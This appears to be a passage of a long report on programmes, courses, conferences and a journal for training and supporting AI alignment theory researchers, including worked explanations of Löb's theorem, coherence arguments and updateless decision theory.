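AFFINE also argues that working under a mentor doesn't encourage the "heroic agency" it wants in future researchers. Christian Szegedy's experience of being misled by respected mentors fits this argument. But a programme can also reduce deference by giving people several mentors who disagree, as ARC does with some of its fellows. AFFINE's mentors disagreed too, and this may have reduced deference more than limiting their role did. A participant who talked to Demski, Ngo and Kosoy in the same month would have heard three quite different views of what to study.

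Peers can also make each other conform. AFFINE wanted good team players who would not disrupt the group, and Ngo objected that this was a bad way to find amazing scientists and could exclude some of the most interesting candidates. He also thought that selecting people for wanting to save the world would make them worse at open-ended theory, and he would rather participants left with a sense of why alignment is interesting than of how hard it is. plex replied that he wanted to exclude only people whose recklessness or lack of curiosity blocked good conversation, and would keep disagreeable people who cared about the truth. But he wanted nearly everyone to take the danger seriously, because he thought the atmosphere depended on it.

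That shared seriousness could make some beliefs hard to question. Several participants wanted to work on governance or public communication. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar but later decided it was an advantage, partly because these participants could learn to see the risk in a way that minor technical breakthroughs would not change. This will protect students from false reassurance if the organisers are right about the risk, but it will make them slower to notice if the organisers are wrong.

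### Teaching taste before having it

Explaining an idea is useful practice for the explainer. According to AFFINE, it forces them to look for a better way to state it, which is a small exercise in finding a frame. The listener can say whether the new version is clearer. But a version can be clearer because it leaves out the difficult part, and two newcomers may not notice.

AFFINE describes its sessions in terms of transmitting and receiving, much as MIRI did in its 2019 guide. Participants are well placed to look for flaws, and AFFINE wants future seminars to include "builder-breaker" workshops, in which one person proposes a solution and then someone looks for a case where it fails. A beginner's counterexample can be as convincing as an expert's, because anyone can check it. Deciding what to do next takes more experience. The proposal may be hopeless or need only a small repair, or the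 case may not matter.

When the organisers first asked for money, Johannes Mayer, who later mentored at the seminar, complained that they seemed to have no model of how people become good at alignment research. In his view, researchers have to notice that they are confused, examine a problem from different angles when there is no obvious next step, and keep going until something becomes clearer. When he tried to teach this, he struggled to get people to seriously attempt the hard problems. They drifted to easier ones or studied linear algebra, which is difficult but has a clear path.

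Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about these difficulties and would work hard to pass on such skills, though they didn't expect most people to acquire them. The seminar and the first two months of the fellowship would focus on understanding the problem, including which approaches predictably fail and why. Those who learned this fastest would be the most promising candidates for learning the research skills over the rest of the year. Without the fellowship, participants got the preparation but little of the training that was meant to follow.

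The mentors gave talks, ran workshops and offered personal guidance. In AFFINE's composite account of a typical day, Ihor Kendiukhov covers problems with expected utility theory, and Demski speaks remotely about the different ways that optimizing a measure can make it misleading. The day also includes a conversation with a mentor about research methods, whereas the session booked through the app is about an existing concept. AFFINE reports that people gained most of their expertise from each other. That may be true of concepts, but research taste would still have to come from someone who already had it.

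### What participants reported and what AFFINE would change

Participants gave an average of 9.1 on a scale of one to ten for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1, although only a month had passed. These scores are weak evidence of learning. The organisers say that the numbers don't matter and that they can't measure their main goal, which was for participants to think freely without worrying about output.

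A more useful finding is that after a month, participants were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. If they counted only fellow participants, that is a quarter of the group. These contacts could matter more than anything a participant learned at Hostačov if they keep people arguing about what would count as an answer. They would have to last for years, though, and the one-month figure is weak evidence that they will, because people who met a month ago are often still in touch.

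Next time, AFFINE plans to state its purpose more clearly and to start with the hard problems and where existing models fall short. It wants fewer scheduled activities and more time at whiteboards. It also hopes to have the app match people by how they think about a problem, not just by which articles they have read. That would be an improvement, because newcomers can read the articles without the seminar.

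The organisers also want each fellow to have a mentor to turn to for open-ended guidance, and they intend to study MIRI's workshops and Wentworth's MATS stream. They had set out to depend less on mentors, but seem to have decided that participants needed more from mentors.

### Refine, an earlier attempt to produce new frames

In 2022 Adam Shimi ran a programme with an even more ambitious aim at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Shimi thought the field needed many more theoretical approaches. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that the available feedback and mentorship concentrated on a few existing approaches. His programme, Refine, paid five people for three months to develop their own. Unlike MATS participants, they had no individual mentors, but Shimi and others commented on their ideas. He wanted researchers with radically different agendas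 rather than successors who would continue somebody else's.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi gives the program a score of zero out of five by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help build the field, and one felt they needed to learn more first.

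Refine missed Shimi's target, but all five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and several researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. AFFINE's participants have praised it similarly, but it did not set a target as definite as Shimi's, so a failure would be harder to identify.

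Shimi blamed several of his own choices. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups in the effective altruist and rationalist communities around LessWrong, so he was unlikely to recruit linguists or sociologists. He thought most participants did well on the traits an independent researcher needs, such as generating ideas or changing course after a mistake, but that each had at least one to improve. He also thought he had spent too much of the programme discussing his own theories and commenting on ideas. He would have preferred to begin with a broad survey of the field and exercises in finding flaws in its models, which is close to what AFFINE now plans.

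His standard may have been too strict. Even a good programme will produce few radically new agendas, and variations on existing ones can be valuable. If each participant had a 10% chance of succeeding, there would be a 59% chance that nobody in a group of five succeeded, but only a 4% chance in a group of thirty. AFFINE's first cohort is therefore large enough to be informative, if someone checks in a few years what its members are working on and has independent researchers judge whether any of it is new.

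Shimi decided not to run another cohort, partly because he had come to doubt the aim. He thought that training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, and he wanted to work on that question himself. AFFINE expects people who understand the problem to be useful in policy and in founding organisations even if they never find a new frame, which partly answers his objection. But the objection still applies to AFFINE's larger hope of producing researchers who do find one.

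### Whether AI makes framing the scarce skill

AFFINE's organisers think this skill will become more valuable as AI improves. They expect models to keep improving faster at well-specified problems than at deciding what the problem is, because it is easier to reward a model for good work when a computer can check the answer. They expect people will then hand much alignment research to AI systems but find it hard to evaluate work they couldn't do themselves, so progress will depend on people who understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions.

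Two mathematical results from late 2026 support the first part of this. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson describes both results on his blog, the first in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), and both proofs have versions that a computer can check. But people had stated both questions decades earlier and agreed on what would settle them, so the proofs are poor evidence about whether AI can find a frame.

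They do show that models can do much more than routine work inside one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Inventing a construction probably takes some of the same judgement as inventing a definition. But finishing the proof shows that a construction works, and nobody has an equivalent test for a definition of trust.

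There is less evidence about conceptual questions. Demski reports that Claude 4.8 makes him feel able to keep making progress where he couldn't before, but he is an experienced theorist who can recognise a bad suggestion. The applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on its taste test scored highly, which suggests that a model can at least imitate good judgement in a short written exercise, though the test wasn't meant for theorists. In neither case did a model choose a new frame that later proved useful, but neither case gives much reason to think that models will remain unable to do so.

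If the organisers are right about the next few years, newcomers will need a different balance of skills. Demski's rule multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, so someone with 9 out of 10 for philosophy and 1 for mathematics now scores 9. If AI raised everyone's effective mathematical skill to 9, that person would score 81, while someone with the opposite strengths would still score 9. This exaggerates the effect, because a researcher still needs enough mathematics to see whether a formal statement captures what they meant.

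The same prediction weakens part of AFFINE's case for peer teaching. A model can already explain a quantilizer at any hour, as often as a participant asks. Participants would still benefit from explaining things themselves, but they would need each other less to understand a published idea. There would be more need for mentors who can tell whether a new idea is any good, and AFFINE finds such mentors scarce.

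## The Iliad course and fellowship

Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment that also runs conferences. It has researchers teach published ideas to newcomers, whereas those at AFFINE's seminar learned them largely from each other. In 2026 Iliad started two programmes: the Iliad Intensive, a month of full-time classes, and the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of research with a mentor. Both cover much more than agent foundations, which gets one day of the Intensive.

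### From a residency to two programmes

Both programmes grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad and PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) held in London in January and February 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, it was mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each would work with a mentor and write a research proposal, which Iliad would then help them submit to funders in the hope of getting 6 to 24 more months of funding.

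The organisers suggested 35 research directions and marked 20 as more developed. The other 15 included "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" and "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection", both central to MIRI's old agenda. A logician interested in self-trust would therefore have had to work out most of the project alone, whereas a physicist who wanted to apply renormalization to neural networks might have joined an existing team.

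Iliad then separated the teaching from the research. The first Intensive, in April 2026, lasted four weeks and covered a different topic on each of its 20 days. Classes ran from 10am to 6pm, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or about 130 hours in total. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants, mainly for their mathematical expertise, and gave each $5,000 for travel and housing. An organiser told one reader, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and studied linear algebra and real analysis alone, that this background would probably have been enough for admission in April.

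The Fellowship is harder to get into. Applicants usually need a doctorate in progress or equivalent research experience, though students who do very well in the Intensive can also get a place. By then Iliad's teachers have watched them solve problems for a month, and should be able to judge them better than from an application form.

*Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) says that fellows are still meant to finish with a research proposal. This is in some ways a better exercise in research taste than a paper, because the fellow has to choose a question and argue that it matters, and doesn't have to pretend to have a result after three months. But funders decide which proposals succeed, and Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI showed how hard they find it to judge this kind of work. Fellows could therefore learn to choose questions that funders like instead of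 ones worth answering.

### Why Iliad expanded so quickly

Iliad planned to run the Intensive every second month. It ran a three-week version in August, and by autumn the Intensive was monthly, in London or Berkeley. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the organisers select people for all these programmes by "estimated mathematical strength". An autumn Fellowship began on 7 September, and Iliad later added three more, starting in October, November and December. The October Fellowship lasts 11 weeks. The November and December ones last 14, although fellows may take two weeks off over the holidays.

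Iliad (2026) said it added the cohorts partly because of the number and quality of applicants. It also wanted people to enter the field as early as possible because "timelines are short", meaning that very capable AI may arrive soon. Soares and Yudkowsky had similar worries about time, but they responded by ending their support for MIRI's agent foundations team. Iliad's decision makes more sense for alignment as a whole than for agent foundations alone, since some other alignment topics can yield results in months.

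The Intensive now reaches many more people than any mentorship stream. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists its cohort size as around 35. If the September, October and November courses each had that many, about 105 people would have taken them, while MATS probably trains only a few people a year in agent foundations. But each of those 105 would have spent a single day on the subject.

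### One day on agent foundations

Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026), in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, released the April curriculum so that others could study it alone and suggest improvements. Around 20 people had contributed to it. The agent foundations day covers six groups of ideas:

  • coherence arguments, about why a capable agent might act as if it had a consistent goal, and the related complete class theorem

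  • Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates for an agent that wants to trust itself

  • tiling agents and Vingean reflection, which concern trust in a successor

  • logical induction, MIRI's way of handling unproved mathematical statements

  • functional and updateless decision theory

  • the thermodynamics of optimization

If a teacher divided the day equally among them, each would get about 65 minutes. Three other days cover related material. One is on AIXI and the axioms behind utility functions, another is on world models, and the third is on natural abstractions and Eisenstat's condensation. Including these, about four of the 20 days cover agent foundations in the broad sense.

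An hour is enough to learn what a decision theory recommends. Updateless decision theory, for instance, tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Suppose someone who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, they pay the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on tails. When the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays the $100 even though it gets nothing in return, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

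Any student can do this calculation, but it is much harder to say whether the example is a reason to pay or a reason to doubt the theory. People who have thought about this question for years disagree, and they learn from each other which further cases might settle it.

### The Löbian obstacle

The obstacle to self-trust is a good subject for exercises because students can prove nearly all of it. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians have known how to construct such sentences since Gödel.

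  1. Suppose the system has a proof of L. It can check that proof, so it also proves that L is provable. By L, P follows, so the system proves P.

  2. The system can go through step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".

  3. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Together these give "if L is provable, then P is true".

  4. That statement is L, so the system has now proved L.

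  5. By step 1, it proves P.

A hypothetical machine acts only after proving that an action is safe. It is considering building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict them. Instead, it would try to reason that any button the successor presses will be safe to press, because the successor will have proved this first.

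That reasoning depends on the statement "if the system proves that pressing the button is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, a machine that can prove this statement can also prove that pressing the button is safe, whatever the button does. If it can prove the corresponding statement for every claim, it can also prove that pressing the button is unsafe, which is the inconsistency that MIRI described.

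One workaround is to give the successor a weaker system. Let system 0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. A machine that uses system 10 can trust a successor that uses system 9, which can trust one that uses system 8. The eleventh machine uses system 0 and cannot approve any successor in this way. An agent that expects to improve itself many times would have reason to avoid losing strength at each step. Researchers call an agent that can approve a successor like itself a tiling agent, because the design could repeat for ever, like the tiles on a floor.

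With a good teacher, a student could prove all this in an afternoon and explain where a proposed workaround fails. They could also derive Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, by taking P to be the false statement 0 = 1. A teacher can test these skills the same day.

The exercise, however, takes for granted that trust should mean proof, and nobody expects a real AI system to act only on proofs. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that the obstacle comes from an unrealistic model and will disappear once agents use probabilities. MIRI's work on logical induction gives this some support, because it includes a result in which a reasoner comes to trust its own later estimates. But Demski knows that work well and still studies tiling. He evidently thinks an important part of the problem remains, though a student could finish all the exercises without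 learning which part.

Students in a class on Löb's theorem also know from the start which theorem applies. By contrast, someone doing research on trust has to work out whether an argument that keeps failing has run into Löb's theorem, some other limit, or a bad definition.

### An argument that the materials overstated

The coherence argument in the April materials is a good example of judgement that a reader could miss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A, and a trader offers it C for A plus a dollar. The agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now owns A again and is three dollars poorer.

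Iliad's materials conclude from examples like this that any agent that reliably avoids "dominated strategies", which leave it strictly worse off for no gain, must behave as if its preferences fit a utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers.

A reader who had published a post against this argument was surprised to find the argument in the course with no reference to the post. The reader admitted bias but thought the controversy had mostly ended in the post's favour. The reader also noted that Kosoy had called this form of the argument a "weak man", meaning a poor version of a position that has better ones.

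However, preferences can have gaps without being circular. Suppose an agent has no preference between a seaside holiday and a mountain holiday. It still has none if someone reduces the value of the seaside holiday by $10, although it prefers the original seaside holiday to the reduced one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the mountain holiday the same number as both seaside holidays while giving the two seaside holidays different numbers.

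A trader could try to exploit this by getting the agent to swap the full seaside holiday for the mountain one, and then the mountain one for the reduced seaside one. But the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It would make the first swap and refuse the second. It avoids the dominated strategy without having a utility function, so the conclusion in the materials doesn't follow.

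This matters for safety because some researchers hope to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make it easier to shut down. An agent with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late would have less reason to resist. Another commenter on Iliad's post replied that the objection was true and important, but thought people believe the conclusion for a different reason, which is that success in many real tasks is something, such as profit, that can be compared across any two outcomes. The commenter asked for concrete examples of agents with such gaps that did these tasks well and still let people shut them down. Nobody in that exchange announced a change to the passage, though Iliad intends to keep revising the materials.

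The course already contained much of what a student would need to find the mistake. The day on idealised agency covers the axioms that give an agent a utility function and what happens without each one. It also briefly distinguishes results about representing preferences from stronger claims about coherence. A good student might have noticed that the argument about trading gives no support to the axiom that the agent can compare any two outcomes.

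But a student who spotted the gap might still not know that researchers had already argued about it, or what they had concluded. Iliad published the materials on 11 May, after the April course had ended, so the students could not have learned this from the comments. They needed a teacher or well-read classmate who had followed the dispute and thought to mention it. Later readers can learn about it if they get as far as the objector's comment.

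This is what Collins calls relational knowledge, and a sentence and a reference would be enough to pass it on. A student would not learn from them how much the gap matters. Both commenters accept the logic, but one wants to see that agents with such preferences could be useful before giving the point much weight in practice. Students would have to judge that for themselves, and hearing the two commenters argue would probably help more than a citation.

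The question matters more now that people use the materials without Iliad's teachers. One commenter put them on a reading list for Dovetail's newest fellows, who reportedly liked them a lot. Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* lists the curriculum as suggested reading for a University of Toronto course in autumn 2026, with room for 60 students. Unlike the Toronto students, who have a professor to ask, someone studying alone has nobody to point out which claims researchers dispute.

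### What the first students thought

According to Iliad, participants in the April course generally liked it and would recommend it, and most thought they would struggle to find anything similar elsewhere. Iliad also admits that the teaching was not always as good as it wanted and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone.

One would expect uneven teaching from a new course with so many contributors, most of whom were there because they knew a subject. Iliad could probably improve the teaching by giving its best teachers more days, but students would then meet fewer specialists. Some modules come with a guide to how they were taught in April, which should help whoever teaches them next. Rapid expansion will make the problem harder, because Iliad now has to find good teachers for a course almost every month, sometimes in a different country.

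The complaint about topics may be harder to fix. A student who came for decision theory also has to spend days on training neural networks and on hidden messages in text, and other students will have the same complaint about decision theory. Iliad already offers some choice. On the day about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, students could either prove theorems or write code. More days like that would help, though breadth also helps newcomers who don't yet know which subject suits them.

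Early on, the organisers noticed that students liked exercises, coding and variety. Exercises are a good way to learn published results because students quickly find out whether they have understood. But a course that follows this preference too closely will favour questions with known answers. Students could also spend an hour on a proposed definition of an agent that later failed, without being told that it had failed, and decide whether they would keep working on it. The teacher could then explain what happened. This would give students some practice at the judgement that Altair and Demski want from researchers, and it would fit into the existing day.

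### Reverse MATS

The Fellowship resembles an idea from 2023. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Gietelink Oldenziel and two other researchers asked how they would use two capable staff and $500,000 to strengthen the field. One of them proposed "Reverse MATS", reasoning that plenty of young people had read a lot about alignment but had no mentor, while many experienced academics had useful skills but knew nothing about alignment and would never attend a programme for beginners. A young person who knew the alignment literature would therefore work as a research assistant for, say, an expert in information theory. The two would look for a connection between their subjects that might grow into a new research agenda.

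The assistant would mainly catch mistakes that are obvious to people in the field. One is to assume that an AI system will pursue whatever its training rewarded, when it may have learned another goal that earned the same rewards. A busy professor could build a whole research programme on that assumption before anyone pointed out the problem, and the assistant could notice it without being a better mathematician than the professor.

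Another participant doubted that young researchers should be central to the plan. This person thought it mattered more to help senior people see the field's questions clearly enough to recognise where their own expertise applied. That could happen more through workshops, conferences and personal contacts than through open applications. The participants also worried that academics might become absorbed in puzzles about agency and lose sight of AI risk. A later commenter argued instead that the field needs more people who are simply puzzled by agency, because concentrating on a few alignment problems could make everyone think alike.

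They agreed that academics would need a reason to take an interest. One of them argued that money would not be enough, because mathematicians have to believe that a problem is interesting, that progress is possible, and that their own methods will help. Someone else had suggested a course in agent foundations, and one participant thought its purpose should be to show academics that the subject has intellectual substance.

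The Intensive is fairly close to that suggestion, though it covers more subjects. Gietelink Oldenziel helped publish its materials. The Fellowship fulfils only part of the Reverse MATS proposal. It brings in mathematicians and physicists and asks them to build on their existing research, which should help them see where their methods apply. But established alignment researchers still mentor the newcomers, as in MATS, although the Fellowship's newcomers have more experience.

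The Fellowship also asks people to move to London or Berkeley for about three months. A doctoral student can often do that, but a professor who has to lecture and supervise students usually can't, especially in autumn. Under Reverse MATS, the junior person would have moved instead. The earlier residency had a remote option for exceptional applicants with academic jobs, which was closer to what a professor would need.

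Whom the fellows meet also matters. According to Ogar, the mentors have a record of connecting deep mathematics with work on real machine learning systems. They can probably warn a physicist about the usual mistakes in alignment, but each has limited time. Fellows in the autumn cohort could also attend the Intensive's lectures and talk to its students, but those students were chosen for mathematics, so many will be as new to alignment as the fellows. The fellowship doesn't include the well-read assistant from the 2023 proposal.

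Some senior mathematicians are entering the field by other routes. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, with himself as scientific director. The institute plans to avoid academic peer review so that it can publish ideas quickly. That makes sense if time is short, but it also removes one chance to catch mistakes. Researchers like Tsimerman are already convinced that the problem is worth their time, so the hardest part of Reverse MATS is done. Iliad could offer them its best Intensive graduates as assistants, preferably ones who have spent enough time around alignment researchers to know which arguments in the course materials to distrust.

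## Conferences on agent foundations and alignment theory

Iliad trains newcomers through its course and fellowship, and it also runs two conference series, mainly for people who already do research. The larger series, ILIAD (in capitals), has met in Berkeley every summer since 2024 and covers most mathematical approaches to alignment. The smaller one, Agent Foundations, meets at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and held its third conference in March 2026. Since MIRI closed its team, these conferences are among the few occasions when many of the field's researchers meet in person.

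### Size, cost and the share of agent foundations

About 120 people attended the first Berkeley conference. ILIAD described it as an "unconference", meaning any participant could propose and lead a session. Tickets were free, people could ask for help with travel and accommodation, and the organisers had many more applicants than places. Later conferences kept this format, and Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people in 2026.

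At ILIAD in 2024, agent foundations was one of four subjects with its own track. The others were singular learning theory and computational mechanics, two mathematical theories that researchers apply to neural networks, and causal incentives, which uses causal models to study agents. John Wentworth led a fifth track on how everything fits together. By 2025 the conference had added debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge, and scalable oversight, which concerns supervising work that people can't easily check themselves.

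If attendance were split evenly among the named subjects, agent foundations' share would have fallen from 25% in 2024 to 17% in 2026, but the number of people would hardly have changed, from about 30 to between 25 and 33. Real attendance was surely less even. In 2024, three of the 11 advertised speakers (Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy) worked on agent foundations. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* preserves a list of 14 people from the 2025 conference's website, about three of whom worked on agent foundations. The list probably understates the field's presence, because it omits Demski and Eisenstat, who both wrote papers for the conference.

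The Pittsburgh meetings have no such competition. For *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, the organisers invited 30 to 40 people to five days of talks and smaller discussions, on subjects from updateless decision theory to infra-Bayesian learning theory. Attendance was free and included lunch and dinner, but the organisers couldn't pay for travel or accommodation, which must have been difficult for independent researchers without a grant. The 2026 meeting was for about 35 people. When a local student asked about coming, Iliad suggested applying but couldn't promise a place.

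The difference in size affects what people can learn from each other. At a five-day meeting of 35 people, someone could talk with each of the others for half an hour, which would take 17 hours in total. With 175 people, it would take 87 hours. People at the larger conference therefore have to know in advance whom to look for, which is usually difficult for newcomers.

### What Demski took from two meetings

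Demski's *Research Reflections* contains the most detailed account of what these conferences pass on. At the 2025 meeting in Pittsburgh, Demski gave roughly the talk he had been giving for a year, then discussed it excitedly with Scott Garrabrant. Looking back, he didn't think the conversation differed much from earlier ones, but this time the ideas seemed concrete enough to use. Over the summer he developed them into a paper for the Berkeley conference.

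Writing the paper changed Demski's view of two theories that Garrabrant had published years before. Cartesian frames describe a situation as a table, with the agent's options along one side and the environment's along the other. Finite factored sets break a set of possibilities into independent factors and use them to reason about which events come first. Demski could already read the results and had admired the work without being closely involved in it. Now he had a reason to use the results and wanted to continue the work.

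A newcomer would probably have gained less from the same conversation. Demski and Garrabrant had been colleagues at MIRI and had written *Embedded Agency* together, so they could leave a lot unsaid. Even so, Demski misunderstood part of it. Garrabrant later explained that he had meant something significantly different, and Demski is now interested in both versions. They discovered the misunderstanding because they kept talking after the conference, whereas two strangers might never have noticed it.

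Demski also had several discussions in Pittsburgh with another researcher, Cole Wyeth. These brought their views closer, and the two have stayed in touch. The most useful thing a conference can offer people who work alone in different cities may be someone to argue with for the next few years.

Writing sometimes conveys ideas that conversation has not. Demski found Eisenstat's thinking about concepts murky for several years, even though Eisenstat belongs to his usual circle. Eisenstat's paper on condensation, written for the 2025 Berkeley conference, clarified some of it. The paper also made Wentworth's natural abstractions seem urgent to Demski, who had long considered them only of theoretical interest.

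The paper also changed Demski's mind about how to define a random variable, the basic element of both his theory and Eisenstat's. Demski had treated a random variable as a way of sorting possible worlds into groups, so that the colour of a ball, for example, would put all the worlds with a red ball together. He took this partly from unpublished work by Garrabrant. Eisenstat used the more standard definition and described how one variable can be mapped to another. Demski decided that Eisenstat had made the better choice and hoped to rebuild his own theory in the same way. He gained some judgement about formalisms from reading a paper, though he had already tried the alternative.

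### Whether the field is converging

Over ten years in AI safety, Demski had seen many research partners start with a common project and then diverge. He blames the field's pre-paradigmatic state. Without agreed standards, researchers must rely on their own sense of progress, and partners eventually disagree deeply about a matter of taste. In 2025 he felt for the first time that this trend was reversing, as he and several colleagues seemed to be reaching similar ideas from different directions. One of ILIAD's founders replied that they had started the conference because they suspected research directions had more in common than people assumed.

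If the researchers had reached the same mathematics independently, that would be good evidence that they have found something important. Eisenstat's case is the strongest, because he ended up extending Wentworth's mathematics despite disagreeing with his philosophy. But these researchers have read each other's work for years and go to the same meetings, so they may have come to agree through mutual influence. Demski cautions that his colleagues may not share his impression, and that it could take years to develop the common idea properly.

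A five-day conference is too short to settle such a question, or to show a newcomer how an expert decides that a problem is no longer worth the effort. A speaker can describe a definition that failed and save the audience from trying it. But the audience hears about the decision to give up only afterward, when the reasons are much clearer than they were at the time.

### From talks to proceedings

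ILIAD's organisers started a peer-reviewed collection of papers to preserve some of what is said at the conference for people who weren't there. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe the collection as a bridge between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent old ideas, and some alignment researchers think academics are slow and afraid of hard problems. The organisers see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

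The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were still satisfied with the quality of the papers. For the 2025 issue, they set a target of two months and paid reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow.

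The 2025 issue also introduced the "reviewer abstract". One reviewer of each accepted paper earned another $100 for writing the summary they would have liked to read first, including the paper's weaknesses and who might find it useful. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, has published three of these abstracts as examples. Daniel Herrmann, who led the agent foundations track in 2024, wrote the one about Demski's paper.

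The paper examines when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would want to rewrite itself. An agent might do so to make its later self act differently, but it has less reason to if it can send its later self advice and trust that the advice will be followed. Demski proves that an agent with this trust never strictly prefers to modify itself in certain "fair" decision problems, which are, roughly, problems that penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. A second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

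Herrmann thinks the definition of fairness may matter more than the theorems. Decision theories are hard to compare because most tests assume an answer to the question in dispute, and an agreed definition of a fair problem could help. He warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, and that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also points out that the framework assumes an agent's instances can recognise each other and coordinate, and that its way of telling those instances apart suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

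This is the sort of comment a colleague would make at a whiteboard, and a student in another country can now read it. Much of it is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which the reviewer wrote down because somebody asked and paid for it. All the reviewing cost about $850 per paper, which was cheap compared with a month of a fellow's time. The student still can't learn from the comment whether to spend a year on fair decision problems.

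### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal's managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, announced it in early 2026 and initially hoped to accept submissions from April. It first took submissions by invitation only, then opened to everyone in October, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*. Iliad helps to run the journal, and Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of both, manages its finances. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. Its seven advisers include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Jacob Tsimerman, although the institute Tsimerman is planning is meant to operate without peer review.

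Riedel and MacKinlay chose a journal over another conference partly to spare authors the wait for a yearly deadline, and partly to bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields. Submissions are public, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper privately with its authors. In an early version of the plan, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for excellent work, with bonuses for speed and for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

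In late October the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One of them, Santiago Cifuentes's theorem about agents and world models, came from the Dovetail fellowship and had one of the two reviewers it needed. Another is about the danger of optimizing an imperfect proxy for human values, and its results favour designs such as quantilizers.

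A third paper is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's proposals, even if no single reviewer has the right goals. This is a version of the old question of when to trust an agent whose actions one can't predict. Suppose a person cares equally about cost and safety, one reviewer cares only about cost, and another only about safety. Either reviewer alone might approve a terrible proposal. But if a proposal passes only when both honestly report that it is an improvement, the person must be better off. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel could overrule one objection, because the remaining reviewers would still include one who cares about cost and one who cares about safety. The paper proves a general version of this condition. It shows that work on agent foundations can reach the journal in a form that an economist could check.

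The Alignment Journal's rules could help get the field's unwritten failures recorded. The journal seeks more negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain, so a researcher who gives up on a definition after two months could publish the reason. Many probably won't, since writing a good paper about a failure might take another month, and the journal also requires each paper to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

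Less formal ideas are harder to publish. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, one reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether very speculative philosophy would be welcome, while admitting that reviewers would struggle to judge it. The organisers called this a big question and asked for examples of papers they should accept. Their later rules allow conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". This standard is sensible for a journal, but much of the work in agent foundations is making ideas that precise, so most of it will have to stay in conversations and forum posts.

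### Logicians and philosophers as critics

In April 2025, a month after the agent foundations meeting, Carnegie Mellon also hosted Progic, a long-running academic workshop on probability and logic. Its theme that year was how rational agents can learn, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Progic 2025*. Haydar's *Progic 2025* (2025) summarises 15 talks given over three days, including Eisenstat's on logical induction, which philosophers also call Garrabrant induction.

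Eisenstat argued that logical induction helps with the problem of old evidence, which philosophers already cared about. In standard probability theory, evidence supports a hypothesis by raising its probability. But if someone is already certain of the evidence, learning it again changes nothing. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, yet it still counted in favour of his theory. This is hard to account for if an ideal reasoner sees every logical consequence at once. A logical inductor takes time to work out what a theory implies, so it can assign the theory a higher probability when it works out that the theory explains something already known.

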